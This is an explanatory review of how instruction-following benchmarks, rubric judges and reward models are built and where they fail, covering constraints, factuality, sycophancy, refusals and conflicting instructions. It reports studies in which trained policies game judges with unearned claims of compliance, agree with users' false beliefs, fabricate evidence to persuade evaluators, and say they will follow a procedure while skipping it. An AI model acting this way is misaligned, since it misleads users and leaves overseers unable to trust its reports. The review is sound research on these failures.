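With three constraints instead of one, pass rates typically drop by about two thirds, for strong and weak models alike. The pass rate falls because each added constraint is another chance to fail. On average, models satisfy between 33% and 40% of individual constraints however many a task has, so adding constraints doesn't make each one harder. Conversation length made no detectable difference, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones.

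Models met 90.6% of the criteria on the rubric tasks but only 37.5% of the constraints on the format tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 led on the rubric tasks, with 76.5% fully correct, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led on the format tasks, with 48.4%.

Separating the tasks keeps the format scores exact but doesn't close the original gap, since a response like "China" could still pass a format task. The programs are also as strict as before. In one task, the last word of each sentence had to be the first word of the next, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it followed a sentence ending in "sea" with one beginning "Sea-light".

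### One invitation, three grades

An example from He and colleagues shows how the choice of grader affects the verdict. The prompt asks for an invitation to a four-year-old's dragon-themed party, and the response comes from a policy trained with their rubric verifier. It begins "Hey there, friends! It's my buddy Timmy's 4th birthday". Here are ten requirements from the prompt, with "around 50 words" read as 40 to 60:

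| Requirement | Checked by | In the response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only five exclamation points | program | ten | fail |
| First paragraph of around 50 words | program | 34 words | fail |
| "DRAGON" in capitals, except in the first paragraph | program | capitals there too | fail |
| The letters of DRAGON on separate lines | program | six lines | pass |
| Bulleted list after the first paragraph | program | three bullets | pass |
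| Whose party it is, and two reasons the child loves dragons | judge | Timmy; they fly and breathe fire | pass |
| Dragon costumes for adults and children, none green | judge | included | pass |
| Presents that match the theme | judge | included | pass |
| A dragon riddle whose answer is how to RSVP | judge | the answer is an email address, but the riddle has no dragon | fail |
| The voice of a friendly dragon | judge | friendly, but calls dragons "they" | debatable |

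The response meets two of the five constraints that the verifiers check, so it fails. On a rubric with all ten requirements, it scores five or six, depending on whether the judge accepts the voice. That gives a reward of 0.5 or 0.6 with partial credit, and 0 under the all-or-nothing rule.

An overall preference compares two responses, so it requires a second one. The paper includes one from a policy trained with an ordinary judge model, which lacked the extra training on expert grading. This response contains nearly the same invitation, followed by a count of its own exclamation points and several full rewrites before breaking off. The verifiers would again pass two of five, and the all-or-nothing rubric would give 0. Almost any parent would choose the first response, so an overall preference easily separates two responses that the verifiers and the rubric score the same.

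Preference judgments can also miss broken rules, since many people would choose a lively invitation with the wrong number of exclamation points over a duller one with exactly the required five. The verifiers, by contrast, would wrongly pass filler text with the right punctuation and layout.

### What judge models cost

LIFT's judge, Gemma 4 31B, was lenient when compared with people who labeled 305 of the same passages. It rejected only 6 of the 227 that people accepted, but it accepted 45 of the 78 that people rejected. Given the whole document instead of the relevant section, it accepted 68 of the 78, which is a good reason to tie constraints to sections. The researchers used another judge's verdicts to select a varied sample, so error rates on ordinary responses may differ.

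Verdicts also depend on the judge. ComplexIF had three judge models grade identical responses, and the choice of judge changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points. The judges ranked the 14 models almost identically, so the scores can still be used to compare models under the same judge. On single criteria, the judges agreed only moderately after correction for chance (a kappa of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect). Disagreement on single criteria matters more in training, where each verdict affects the policy.

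In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far a policy exploits a judge's grading errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with rubric rewards. At regular intervals, they asked three stronger judges to check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge on medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the more accurate and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

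About a third of the wrong credits went to responses that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The dragon riddle has such a criterion, and a careless judge would pass a response just because its answer is an email address.

Using a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, solved only part of the problem. Strong judges still preferred the trained policy when they had the rubric and the starting model when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly listed things to include, so they did little to penalize errors or padding.

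Policies can also learn to address the judge. Early in their experiments, He and colleagues found that some responses included remarks such as "all instructions are followed", apparently because these raised the score. They added two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against cut-off responses, and report that this solved the problem.

Mehta and colleagues try to prevent errors before training. Whoever writes a criterion grades a response by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. They then edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. In one case, a judge ruled that "his heart" broke a ban on alliteration, so the writer revised the criterion to define alliteration. Every criterion requires expert time, and their 75-prompt benchmark alone has 1,559 criteria.

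Using several judges helps only with some errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real merit, $B$ is bias (toward long answers, for example) and $\epsilon$ is random error. Averaging several judges reduces $\epsilon$, but any bias the judges share remains, and a policy can learn to exploit it. It also multiplies the bill. ComplexIF's rubric tasks need about 4,400 judge calls for each model tested (1,471 tasks and three judges), while its format tasks need none.

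Some tasks allow a more objective check of the answer. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) starts with tasks that a model already solves. It derives constraints from the model's own successful answer, adds them to the prompt, and measures how often the model still solves the task. The original answer satisfies all the new constraints, so the task is still solvable. But the method needs a reliable way to check whether the task was solved, which exists for a math problem but not for a party invitation.

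### Tests of policies and tests of reward models

The wider a test's coverage, the more it depends on a judge's opinion:

| Test | Does it grade the answer? | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench | no | program |
| ComplexIF, format tasks | no | program |
| ComplexIF, rubric tasks | through criteria | mostly judge models |
| LIFT-Bench | yes, by section | program and judge model |
| AdvancedIF | through criteria | judge model |

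LIFT-Bench, AdvancedIF and ComplexIF were each introduced as tests of policies, and none requires a reward model to rank responses. AdvancedIF has served as a downstream test of reward signals, both in the comparison of all-or-nothing and partial credit and in Rao and Callison-Burch's work with rubric scores. LIFT-Bench served a similar purpose in the comparison with IFTrain. ComplexIF has so far been used only to test existing models.

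A separate group of benchmarks, including PPE, Precise IF and one by Wen and colleagues, tests graders directly. On the Wen benchmark, judge models did worse than people even with a checklist. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) tests judge models one constraint at a time and labels each constraint as met, partly met (which would suit the dragon riddle) or missed.

Newer rubric-based reward models are still tested mostly on older benchmarks. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) introduces the reward model ReVeR and tests it by best-of-16 selection on IFEval and MulDimIF, another constraint benchmark. According to the benchmarks' checkers, a perfect selector could gain 14.6 points over a single response on one benchmark and 20.3 on the other. For policies trained with DPO, the paper adds IFBench and Arena-Hard. The average score rose from 53.9 to 57.9 with ReVeR, compared with 55.5 for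 the earlier Rubric-ARM.

A developer could turn LIFT-Bench or AdvancedIF into a direct test by sampling several responses to each prompt and picking the best with the published grading method. But much of the answer key would then come from a judge model, so a reward model would gain points for sharing the judge's leniency and lose points for avoiding its mistakes. People would have to label the responses to prevent this. He et al. collected such labels to train and check their rubric verifier, and the same kind of data could test a reward model.

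## Honesty and harm avoidance, which a constraint check does not measure

Suppose a user asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, and wants at most 25 words with "innings" appearing at least twice. Here are two possible responses:

- "A Test lasts up to five days with two innings per side, while a one-day match gives each side one innings of 50 overs."
- "A Test gives each side one innings of 50 overs, while a one-day match lasts up to five days with two innings per side."

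The first response is true, and the second has the two games the wrong way round. Both use the same 24 words in a different order, so a verifier that counts words, letters or keywords cannot distinguish them and would pass both.

If true and false answers earn the same reward, something else determines which kind the policy learns to write. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that when several kinds of response share the highest reward, even a tiny change to the reward can switch the best policy from one kind to another. In the cricket example, a bonus of 0.001 for the false answer would be enough. The proof applies to a perfectly optimized policy, and Xu also shows that a reward for keeping some randomness makes the switch gradual. In practice, a reward model often breaks the tie, so a developer needs to know whether reward models favor true answers.

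### An answer key for facts

The Factuality part of RewardBench 2 has 475 prompts from real users, one of which asks about the same two forms of cricket. Malik and colleagues built each set of four responses in these steps:

1. Several language models answered the prompt, some of them with an added instruction to make subtle factual errors.
2. GPT-4o labeled each response accurate or inaccurate.
3. The researchers put one accurate response together with three inaccurate ones.
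4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet independently picked the most accurate of the four. If its choice differed from GPT-4o's, the researchers discarded the set.

The last step removed about 30% of the sets. In the cricket set, one rejected response describes a nonexistent "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes in Test matches.

Requiring two judges to agree catches mistakes that only one of them makes. If both make the same mistake, it goes into the answer key, and a reward model that judges the item correctly loses a point. The last step also removes sets whose errors are subtle enough to divide the judges, so the test is probably easier than error detection in general. Reward models did worst on errors that language models had made without being told to, but using only those errors would have left fewer items.

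The 21 leading reward models scored between 67.4% and 87.2% on Factuality, and each scored lower on Precise IF. A reward model's Precise IF score is little help in predicting where in that range it will fall. Claude Opus 4 and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B both scored 41.9% on Precise IF, but 82.7% and 74.1% respectively on Factuality.

A model can give a false answer by mistake, without being dishonest. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines dishonesty as making statements that contradict the model's own beliefs in order to get a person to accept them. Factuality scores can't separate lies from mistakes. Two other kinds of test come closer to measuring honesty. One keeps the answer the same and varies how confidently the response states it, and the other adds a user who already holds an opinion.

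### Confident errors and hedged truths

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of RewardBench 2. They took correct and incorrect answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some. A reward model that can do the task should rank the four versions like this:

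$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

A reward model should slightly lower the score of a correct answer when it is hedged, and raise the score of a wrong one. But all five reward models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they were hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a policy with such a reward model would teach it to stop expressing uncertainty, whether or not its answers were correct.

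*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with a similar result. Reward models scored the same response higher when it ended with a higher confidence rating.

This bias turns out to be fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues recorded a reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes just before the score) for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of every new response before computing its score:

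$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

After this correction, each reward model still preferred direct answers on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, but preferred hedged answers where it had ranked them wrongly. The models therefore contained some information about their own uncertainty that the bias had hidden. The correction did not significantly lower their accuracy on RewardBench 2.

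A reward model's preference about length can also outweigh correctness. On school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues compared a wrong answer with either a concise correct answer (171 words on average) or a verbose one (477 words). The oldest of the five reward models was much more likely to choose the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was verbose. A bias toward short answers could raise a reward model's constraint score on prompts with an upper word limit while making the model worse at recognizing correct answers.

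### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. Fein and colleagues measured how often a reward model abandons a correct ranking when the user suggests a different answer. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did so 51.0% of the time on multiple-choice mathematics problems and 11.7% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers. In 2025 the same reward model had the highest score on Precise IF, which tests whether a reward model notices violated constraints, such as a missing emoji. A high score on that test therefore does not rule out sycophancy.

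Removing a single direction from the activations worked for hedging but did not work well for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues suggest that agreement is more entangled with other qualities of a response.

Part of the problem comes from the human preferences used to train reward models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews an analysis of preference data published by Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one. In another study in the same review, 11 language models were tested on moral conflicts, which may have no answer key. The models affirmed whichever side the user had taken in 48% of cases.

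Telling a judge model to avoid sycophancy may not be enough. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used Gemma, an open model from Google, to compare responses according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The paper then fitted a reward model that scores a response as a weighted sum of rubric grades. The weight on sycophancy came out positive, so the reward model favored what the constitution discourages. But because this kind of reward model has a visible weight for each quality, a developer can find the fault and correct it. Penalizing sycophancy reduced the influence of users' stated opinions.

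#### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference makes a trained policy more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $p$ be the probability that the starting policy agrees with it. In the simplest case, every agreeing response earns $\delta$ more reward than every response that corrects the user. If $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards, the trained policy agrees with probability $p'$, where

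$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\beta\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the formula gives:

| Optimization pressure $\beta$ | Policy that first agreed 20% of the time | Policy that first agreed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 40% | 3% |
| 4 | 65% | 7% |

Training has little effect on a policy that already gets the facts right, and so rarely agrees with the false belief, but a large effect on one that is split between agreeing and correcting. In general, rewards vary within each group of responses, and light training increases agreement if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. Under strong optimization pressure, the few highest-scoring responses matter most.

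Best-of-N selection has a similar effect without any training. If the policy agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing response outscores every correction, best-of-16 returns an agreeing response about 97% of the time.

To see how often real reward models meet this condition, Shapira and colleagues collected 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses to each of many prompts with false premises, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had a higher average reward on a nontrivial fraction of prompts. The gap between the two averages also predicted whether a policy would become more or less sycophantic.

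They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing responses, just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its original level. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.5. Applying the penalty requires knowing which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it, which a word counter can't determine.

The same condition applies when the reward comes from a verifier. Suppose a prompt contains a false premise and limits the response to 50 words. Agreeing takes few words, so 90% of agreeing responses might pass, while only 60% of corrections pass because they need an explanation. Agreement would then earn 0.3 more reward on average, and training on the word limit would make the policy more sycophantic. A program can therefore favor agreement without containing any rule about it, although these numbers are invented and a minimum length could have the opposite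 effect.

A checkable property such as length can't serve as a warning sign for sycophancy either. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, one group found that a policy trained to exploit either a reward model's length bias or its sycophancy also became worse on the other, which suggests that long answers and flattery go together. But when another group trained models to be warmer, the models became more sycophantic while their responses shrank from 877 to 734 characters.

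#### Persuasion without correctness

A response can also win approval by arguing well for a wrong answer. Xu discusses a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, who trained a policy with a reward model based on human preferences. Human evaluators rated the trained policy 9.4 points higher than before, but its correctness fell by 1.8 points. The policy had learned to fabricate evidence, make consistent but fallacious arguments, and write code that was hard to read but passed superficial checks. More ratings from the same evaluators would not have revealed the problem, because the policy was persuading them.

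### A policy that vouches for itself

A policy can also mislead a judge about its own work. He et al. had to add a rubric criterion against remarks such as "all instructions are followed". The October 2026 paper *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* shows what can happen without such a criterion.

The paper's own reward model, ReVeR, divides its rubric into hard rules, such as a word limit, and principles, such as vivid language. A response either meets a hard rule or doesn't, while each principle gets a score from 0 to 100. If a response meets $h$ hard rules and its principle scores average $m$, the reward is

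$$S = h + \frac{m}{101}$$

The second part is always below 1, so a response that meets one more hard rule than another wins, no matter how well the other is written. ReVeR's judge can write and run a short program to check a mechanical rule.

Rubric-ARM, a reward model that competes with ReVeR, judges responses only by reading them. In one test, a prompt required the letter "p" at least 15 times. One response had 16 and the other had 13. Both models' rubrics included the correct rule. ReVeR's judge used a program to count and chose the right response in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge chose the wrong one every time, and its output once included the claim that only the response with 13 met the requirement.

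A judge that can't count has to rely on other signs that a response followed the instructions, and a policy can learn to supply them. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using a different reward model for each. The table includes the simpler of two ReVeR versions:

| | Starting policy | Rubric-RM | Rubric-ARM | ReVeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (judge model) | 52.9 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 52.5 |
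| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 53.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 52.5 |
| IFEval, strict, by prompt | 72.1 | 75.0 | 63.4 | 76.0 |
| IFEval, loose, by prompt | 74.5 | 78.6 | 75.4 | 79.7 |
| IFEval responses ending in a summary or self-assessment (of 541) | 10 | 17 | 133 | 15 |
| Of these, explicit claims of compliance | 1 | 1 | 56 | 2 |
| Capitalization constraints failed on MulDimIF | 4% | 34% | 63% | 7% |

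The policy trained with Rubric-ARM gained 9.1 points on Arena-Hard, but only 2.5 after adjustment for style. It also ended 133 of its 541 IFEval responses with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these endings contained a claim of compliance. On MulDimIF, 228 of its 1,200 responses contained such a claim, and the policy failed 63% of the constraints on capital letters.

Here the constraint check caught the fault that the judge model rewarded. The policy's strict IFEval score fell by 8.7 points, while its Arena-Hard score rose more than any other policy's. Loose scoring, which can ignore a first or last line and bold marks, added 12 points, so most of the drop came from what the policy had added around its answers. A developer who looked only at the loose score would have seen a small improvement over the starting policy.

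But the verifiers detected the claims only indirectly, when the extra text broke a constraint such as a required ending. A response with factual errors and self-praise would still pass if it stayed within the word limit. The paper doesn't report how many of the 56 claims were false, and some of those responses may have complied. The claims also don't explain all the failures. The policy trained with Rubric-RM made only one such claim on IFEval but still failed 34% of the capitalization constraints on MulDimIF.

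Testing the reward models directly would have led the developer to the wrong one. Rubric-ARM scored higher than Rubric-RM on Precise IF (41.9% against 34.4%) and on pairs of IFEval responses (70.8% against 67.0%). But the policy trained with Rubric-ARM scored 11.6 points lower on strict IFEval than the one trained with Rubric-RM.

This may not happen in every training run. The paper that introduced Rubric-ARM reported a 3.7-point gain on IFEval with the same starting policy and algorithm. The two papers share two authors, so rivalry probably doesn't explain the difference. It may be due to the training prompts or to chance, since each policy in the later paper was trained only once.

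### Promised work that leaves no trace in the text

Some instructions concern how a model does a task, and the finished response may look the same whether or not the model obeyed. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an AI assistant to open each of fifty files individually. The assistant agrees, then summarizes all fifty with a single batched command. A verifier could confirm that the report has fifty entries, but the entries would not show whether the assistant had opened each file individually.

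Shin compared what models said with the logs of the tools they used. The compliance gap is the share of sessions in which a model says it will follow the procedure minus the share in which it does. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions and followed it in none, a gap of 100 percentage points. The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions run under default conditions. All six models are from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current models.

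When instructed, the models kept an audit trail 97% of the time, masked private data 4% of the time, and read files one by one 0% of the time. Shin attributes the pattern to what training rewards. A simpler explanation is that an audit trail is a visible product, so its absence would be noticed. Convenience also matters, since compliance rose from 0% to about 75% after Shin removed the tools that let a model hand off the work.

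Nine people then read only the text of the sessions and tried to tell which ones had followed the procedure. They identified none of the 15 that had. Language models used as auditors identified 40% on average. The sample is small, but the result fits the data processing inequality, a principle from information theory which implies that a reader can learn no more about the model's actions than the text contains. If a model would write exactly the same summary whether or not it followed the procedure, no reader can tell from the summary which it did.

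Shin's conclusion that the gap is undetectable from text alone is too strong as a general rule, because how much the text reveals depends on the task. Shin planted errors in the files because a model that skips the reading may miss them, and a summary that overlooks them is evidence that the model didn't read carefully.

Shin also argues that the gap is inevitable when training rewards only text. The 97% compliance on audit trails suggests that the gap also depends on the task. The remedy is close to the idea behind IFEval, since a program can easily check "Open each file individually" if it reads the tool log instead of the response.

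### When the right response is a refusal

The verifier did not distinguish the true cricket answer from the false one, but with a harmful request it can score the wrong response higher. Suppose a user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, in a numbered list of exactly eight steps. A dangerous guide with eight steps passes, while a short refusal fails because it has no list. Training with this verifier would therefore reward the guide and not the refusal.

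A policy could satisfy both demands by giving eight numbered reasons not to build the device, but a verifier would score that response no higher than a guide to building it. A developer can avoid the conflict by leaving harmful requests out of the constraint prompts. The verifier then no longer penalizes refusals, but the constraint scores don't measure whether the policy refuses harmful requests.

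The tattoo gun request comes from the Safety part of RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model prefers a suitable refusal. Its 450 prompts draw on CoCoNot, an earlier collection of requests that a model should decline at least in part. Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o assess responses with a separate rubric for each kind of request, then checked every item by hand. They left out categories where people disagree about what a model should do, such as subjective questions. Recent models mostly declined the remaining requests, so the researchers also used deliberately permissive models to get enough harmful responses.

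Each Safety item contains one response that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that always scored refusals highest would get 100%. The test penalizes a preference for harmful help but not a preference for needless refusal. Testing for needless refusal would take harmless requests, each with one helpful response and three refusals. The 21 leading reward models scored between 88.1% and 96.9%, but these scores don't show how many of them would also prefer a refusal to a good answer to a harmless question, such as one about kitchen knives.

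### Whether instruction training changes refusals

Malik and colleagues also trained reward models from successive versions of the same language models, using the same combined set of preference pairs. Tulu 3 8B went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on example responses), then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For Llama and Qwen, the table compares the base model with the developer's finished "Instruct" version:

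| Reward model built on | Precise IF | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 38.8 | 73.3 | 89.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 38.8 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 76.4 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 36.2 | 72.0 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.4 | 74.3 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 36.2 | 69.9 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 44.4 | 74.7 | 79.8 |

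For Tulu, the Safety score fell by almost four points after the first stage, while the Precise IF score hardly moved. Malik and colleagues take this as a sign that a language model's strengths and weaknesses at each stage carry over to the reward model built on it. The decline is somewhat uncertain, because with 450 prompts the standard error of such a difference is about two points for independent samples, and somewhat less here because the stages were scored on the same prompts. The decline also didn't appear when the researchers used only one source of preference pairs. Safety scores at the three stages were 81.1, 81.3 and 81.8 with the Tulu pairs alone, and 88.0, 90.4 and 89.3 with the Skywork pairs alone.

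The Llama and Qwen rows are stronger evidence against inferring safety from a constraint score. In both families, the reward model built on the Instruct version scored 8.2 points higher on Precise IF, but safety rose by 6.9 points for Llama and fell by 3.3 for Qwen. The Qwen decline could be chance, but Qwen clearly didn't share Llama's improvement.

These scores are for reward models, and "Instruct" training covers much more than constraints. Published refusal rates from before and after constraint training are hard to find. There is some evidence that training a policy to follow instructions can make it refuse more often or less often.

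InstructGPT, the best-known case of too little refusal, wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when users asked for it. The opposite concern, needless refusal, appears in *Rufus-Air* (2026), the report on an open recipe for training language models. The recipe's instruction-following stage includes prompts on length, structure and keywords, as well as conversations in which the user challenges rules set by a system prompt. In some of the training data, the expected response was to decline the user's request, and the developers reduced the number of these cases to keep the model from refusing too often.

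The effect may therefore depend more on the mixture of prompts than on constraint training itself. An experiment by Xu supports this, though it did not involve constraints. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model on safety, human values and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each type. Slightly changing the safety reward model shifted scores on a range of safety and values benchmarks, and so did removing about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. Xu trained only one model per condition, so ordinary variation between runs could account for part of the shifts.

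Constraint training can also affect honesty or refusals through neglect, because skills that a reward ignores can decline while the policy learns something else. Xu cites experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of correct answers from 13.6% to 28.4% but lowered its share of responses that met all the user's constraints from 16.0% to 10.5%. Training that rewarded only constraint following would neglect honesty and suitable refusal in the same way.

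*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes a minimum standard for the first situation: developers who train on verifiable tasks should either include instructions or format in the reward or test instruction following separately. By the same reasoning, developers who train on constraints would need to test honesty and refusals separately. The paper also warns that safety training can, in turn, lower scores in mathematics and programming unless developers balance it carefully.

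### What the benchmarks claim to measure

Constraint benchmarks can fairly leave out honesty and harm avoidance. Zhou and colleagues built IFEval to test whether models follow instructions that a program can verify. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether that skill extends to unfamiliar constraints. When they report better "out-of-domain performance", they mean performance on new constraints and do not claim that the policy has become more truthful or more careful.

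Larger evaluations also often test instruction following separately from honesty and harm avoidance. RewardBench 2 has six parts, and it scores Precise IF (instruction following) separately from Factuality and Safety. In its report, Shanghai AI Lab lists IFEval under general capabilities, alongside programming and mathematics, and puts tests for dishonesty under pressure in a different part, on strategic deception and scheming.

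Reporting a constraint score by itself and calling it alignment is a mistake. There is little practical excuse for doing so with a reward model, since all of RewardBench 2, including its Factuality and Safety subsets, runs in minutes.

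## Ambiguous requests and conflicting instructions

A tester can write an answer key for a factual question about cricket, but some requests call for judgment and have more than one defensible response. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. Recipes normally repeat words such as "the", "add" and "cream", so a detailed one can hardly follow this rule.

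An assistant could follow the rule to the letter and give a very short recipe. It could write a proper recipe, repeat some words and say so. It could also ask what the user has in mind. A verifier that ignores case and punctuation would give these results:

| Response | Verifier |
|---|---|
| "Whisk yolks with sugar. Fold in mascarpone. Dip ladyfingers into espresso. Layer, dust cocoa, chill overnight." | pass |
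| A full recipe with quantities, and a note that it repeats some words | fail |
| "Must even small words like 'the' appear only once?" | pass |
| "Do you want the short version or the full one?" | fail |

Someone playing a word game would want the 16-word recipe, while someone with guests coming would probably prefer the full one. The verifier gives the two questions different results only because one contains "the" twice.

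### Why the reward model has no defined target

Malik and colleagues found it unclear whether a good answer that misses the constraint should score above a poor one that meets it. A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose a reward model scores a response as

$$r = q + \lambda v$$

where $q$ is response quality from 0 to 1, $v$ is 1 if the response meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the constraint. If the full recipe has a quality of 0.9 and the 16-word recipe 0.5, the short one wins whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.4.

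The Precise IF test can't show whether a reward model's $\lambda$ is above or below 0.4. The four responses in each set are about equally good, so any positive $\lambda$ puts the passing response first. Two reward models with $\lambda$ values of 0.1 and 10 could both get perfect scores and then train policies that handle the tiramisu request in opposite ways. In practice the responses differ slightly in quality, so a large $\lambda$ scores well more reliably, and the test somewhat favors reward models that put the constraint first.

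No single value of $\lambda$ would be right, because the word-game player and the cook want different weights for the same prompt. The formula also doesn't account for clarifying questions, which help only in the next turn.

### What test designers remove

An answer key needs one right answer for each item, so the designers of these benchmarks removed many cases that call for judgment:

| Test | What the designers removed |
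|---|---|
| IFBench | prompts on which a model could satisfy only the request or only the constraint |
| RewardBench 2, Precise IF | the strictest word-level constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet |
| RewardBench 2, Safety | underspecified requests and subjective questions, among others |
| IF-RewardBench | instructions with unreasonable, ambiguous or inconsistent constraints, and 28.8% of the preferences between responses |

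Reviewers rejected some of those preferences for other reasons. Wen and colleagues also told them to remove ambiguous pairs in which both responses broke a constraint but the losing response broke it less severely. Removing these pairs leaves out the question of how far an assistant may bend a rule.

Even tests of conflicting instructions avoid vague cases. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model write an opposite for each constraint, such as "Respond in French" for "Respond in English", and rejects constraints too vague to have a clear opposite. *SEIF* (2026) applies a similar standard to training prompts. Its filter counts a prompt as conflicting only if the constraints are provably incompatible, and treats tight word limits as difficult, not conflicting. The tiramisu prompt would pass this filter, since a recipe without repeated words is possible.

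These exclusions are reasonable, because an item with a disputed answer would unfairly penalize some reward models. But the excluded cases are not rare. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined two collections of response pairs, drawn mainly from real user requests, in which each pair had several labels. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. In a hand-checked sample, about a fifth of the disagreements involved an underspecified request, where each response reflected a different valid reading. That works out to roughly 5% to 8% of all pairs.

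### Conflicts that a rule can settle

Some conflicts have a right answer by convention. If a developer's system prompt requires one format and the user asks for another, the system prompt usually takes priority, so a tester can label the response that obeys it as the better one.

IF-RewardBench includes some of these conflicts, in instructions taken from IHEval. Wen and colleagues report the Kendall correlations on this part separately. A negative one means that the model usually prefers the wrong response. The table sets these correlations beside the same models' Precise IF scores:

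| | Precise IF | Correlation on the IHEval instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 0.161 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3% | 0.211 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.1% | −0.474 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | −0.489 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.8% | −0.406 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 34.4% | −0.269 |

Of the 16 models tested, 14 had negative correlations, including all seven dedicated reward models. If there were no ties, the Skywork model's correlation of −0.489 would mean that it ordered only about 26% of pairs correctly. It can often identify which response meets a constraint, but it usually scores the response that meets the user's constraint higher when the system prompt should take priority.

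The sample has only about 50 instructions, but correlations this far below zero are unlikely to be noise. One likely cause is that preference labelers usually judge a response from the user's point of view. A developer who sets rules in a system prompt and then trains with such a reward model could teach the policy to drop those rules whenever a user objects.

### Contradictions within one request

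No such rule applies when one person asks for two incompatible things. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with 100 detailed requests and adds constraints that contradict earlier ones. One prompt asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. The paper considers it best to point out the contradiction and ask which constraint the user wants.

Models often recognized conflicting instructions when asked to look for them. On requests with a single conflict, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 84.9% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%. In ordinary use, they mostly didn't mention the conflicts. On requests with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned the conflict in 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and choosing a solution itself in 9%.

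Newer work with video has similar results. *VCIFBench* (2026) includes 100 instructions about videos whose constraints are reasonable separately but impossible together. Out of 1,000 responses, only 60 identified a conflict.

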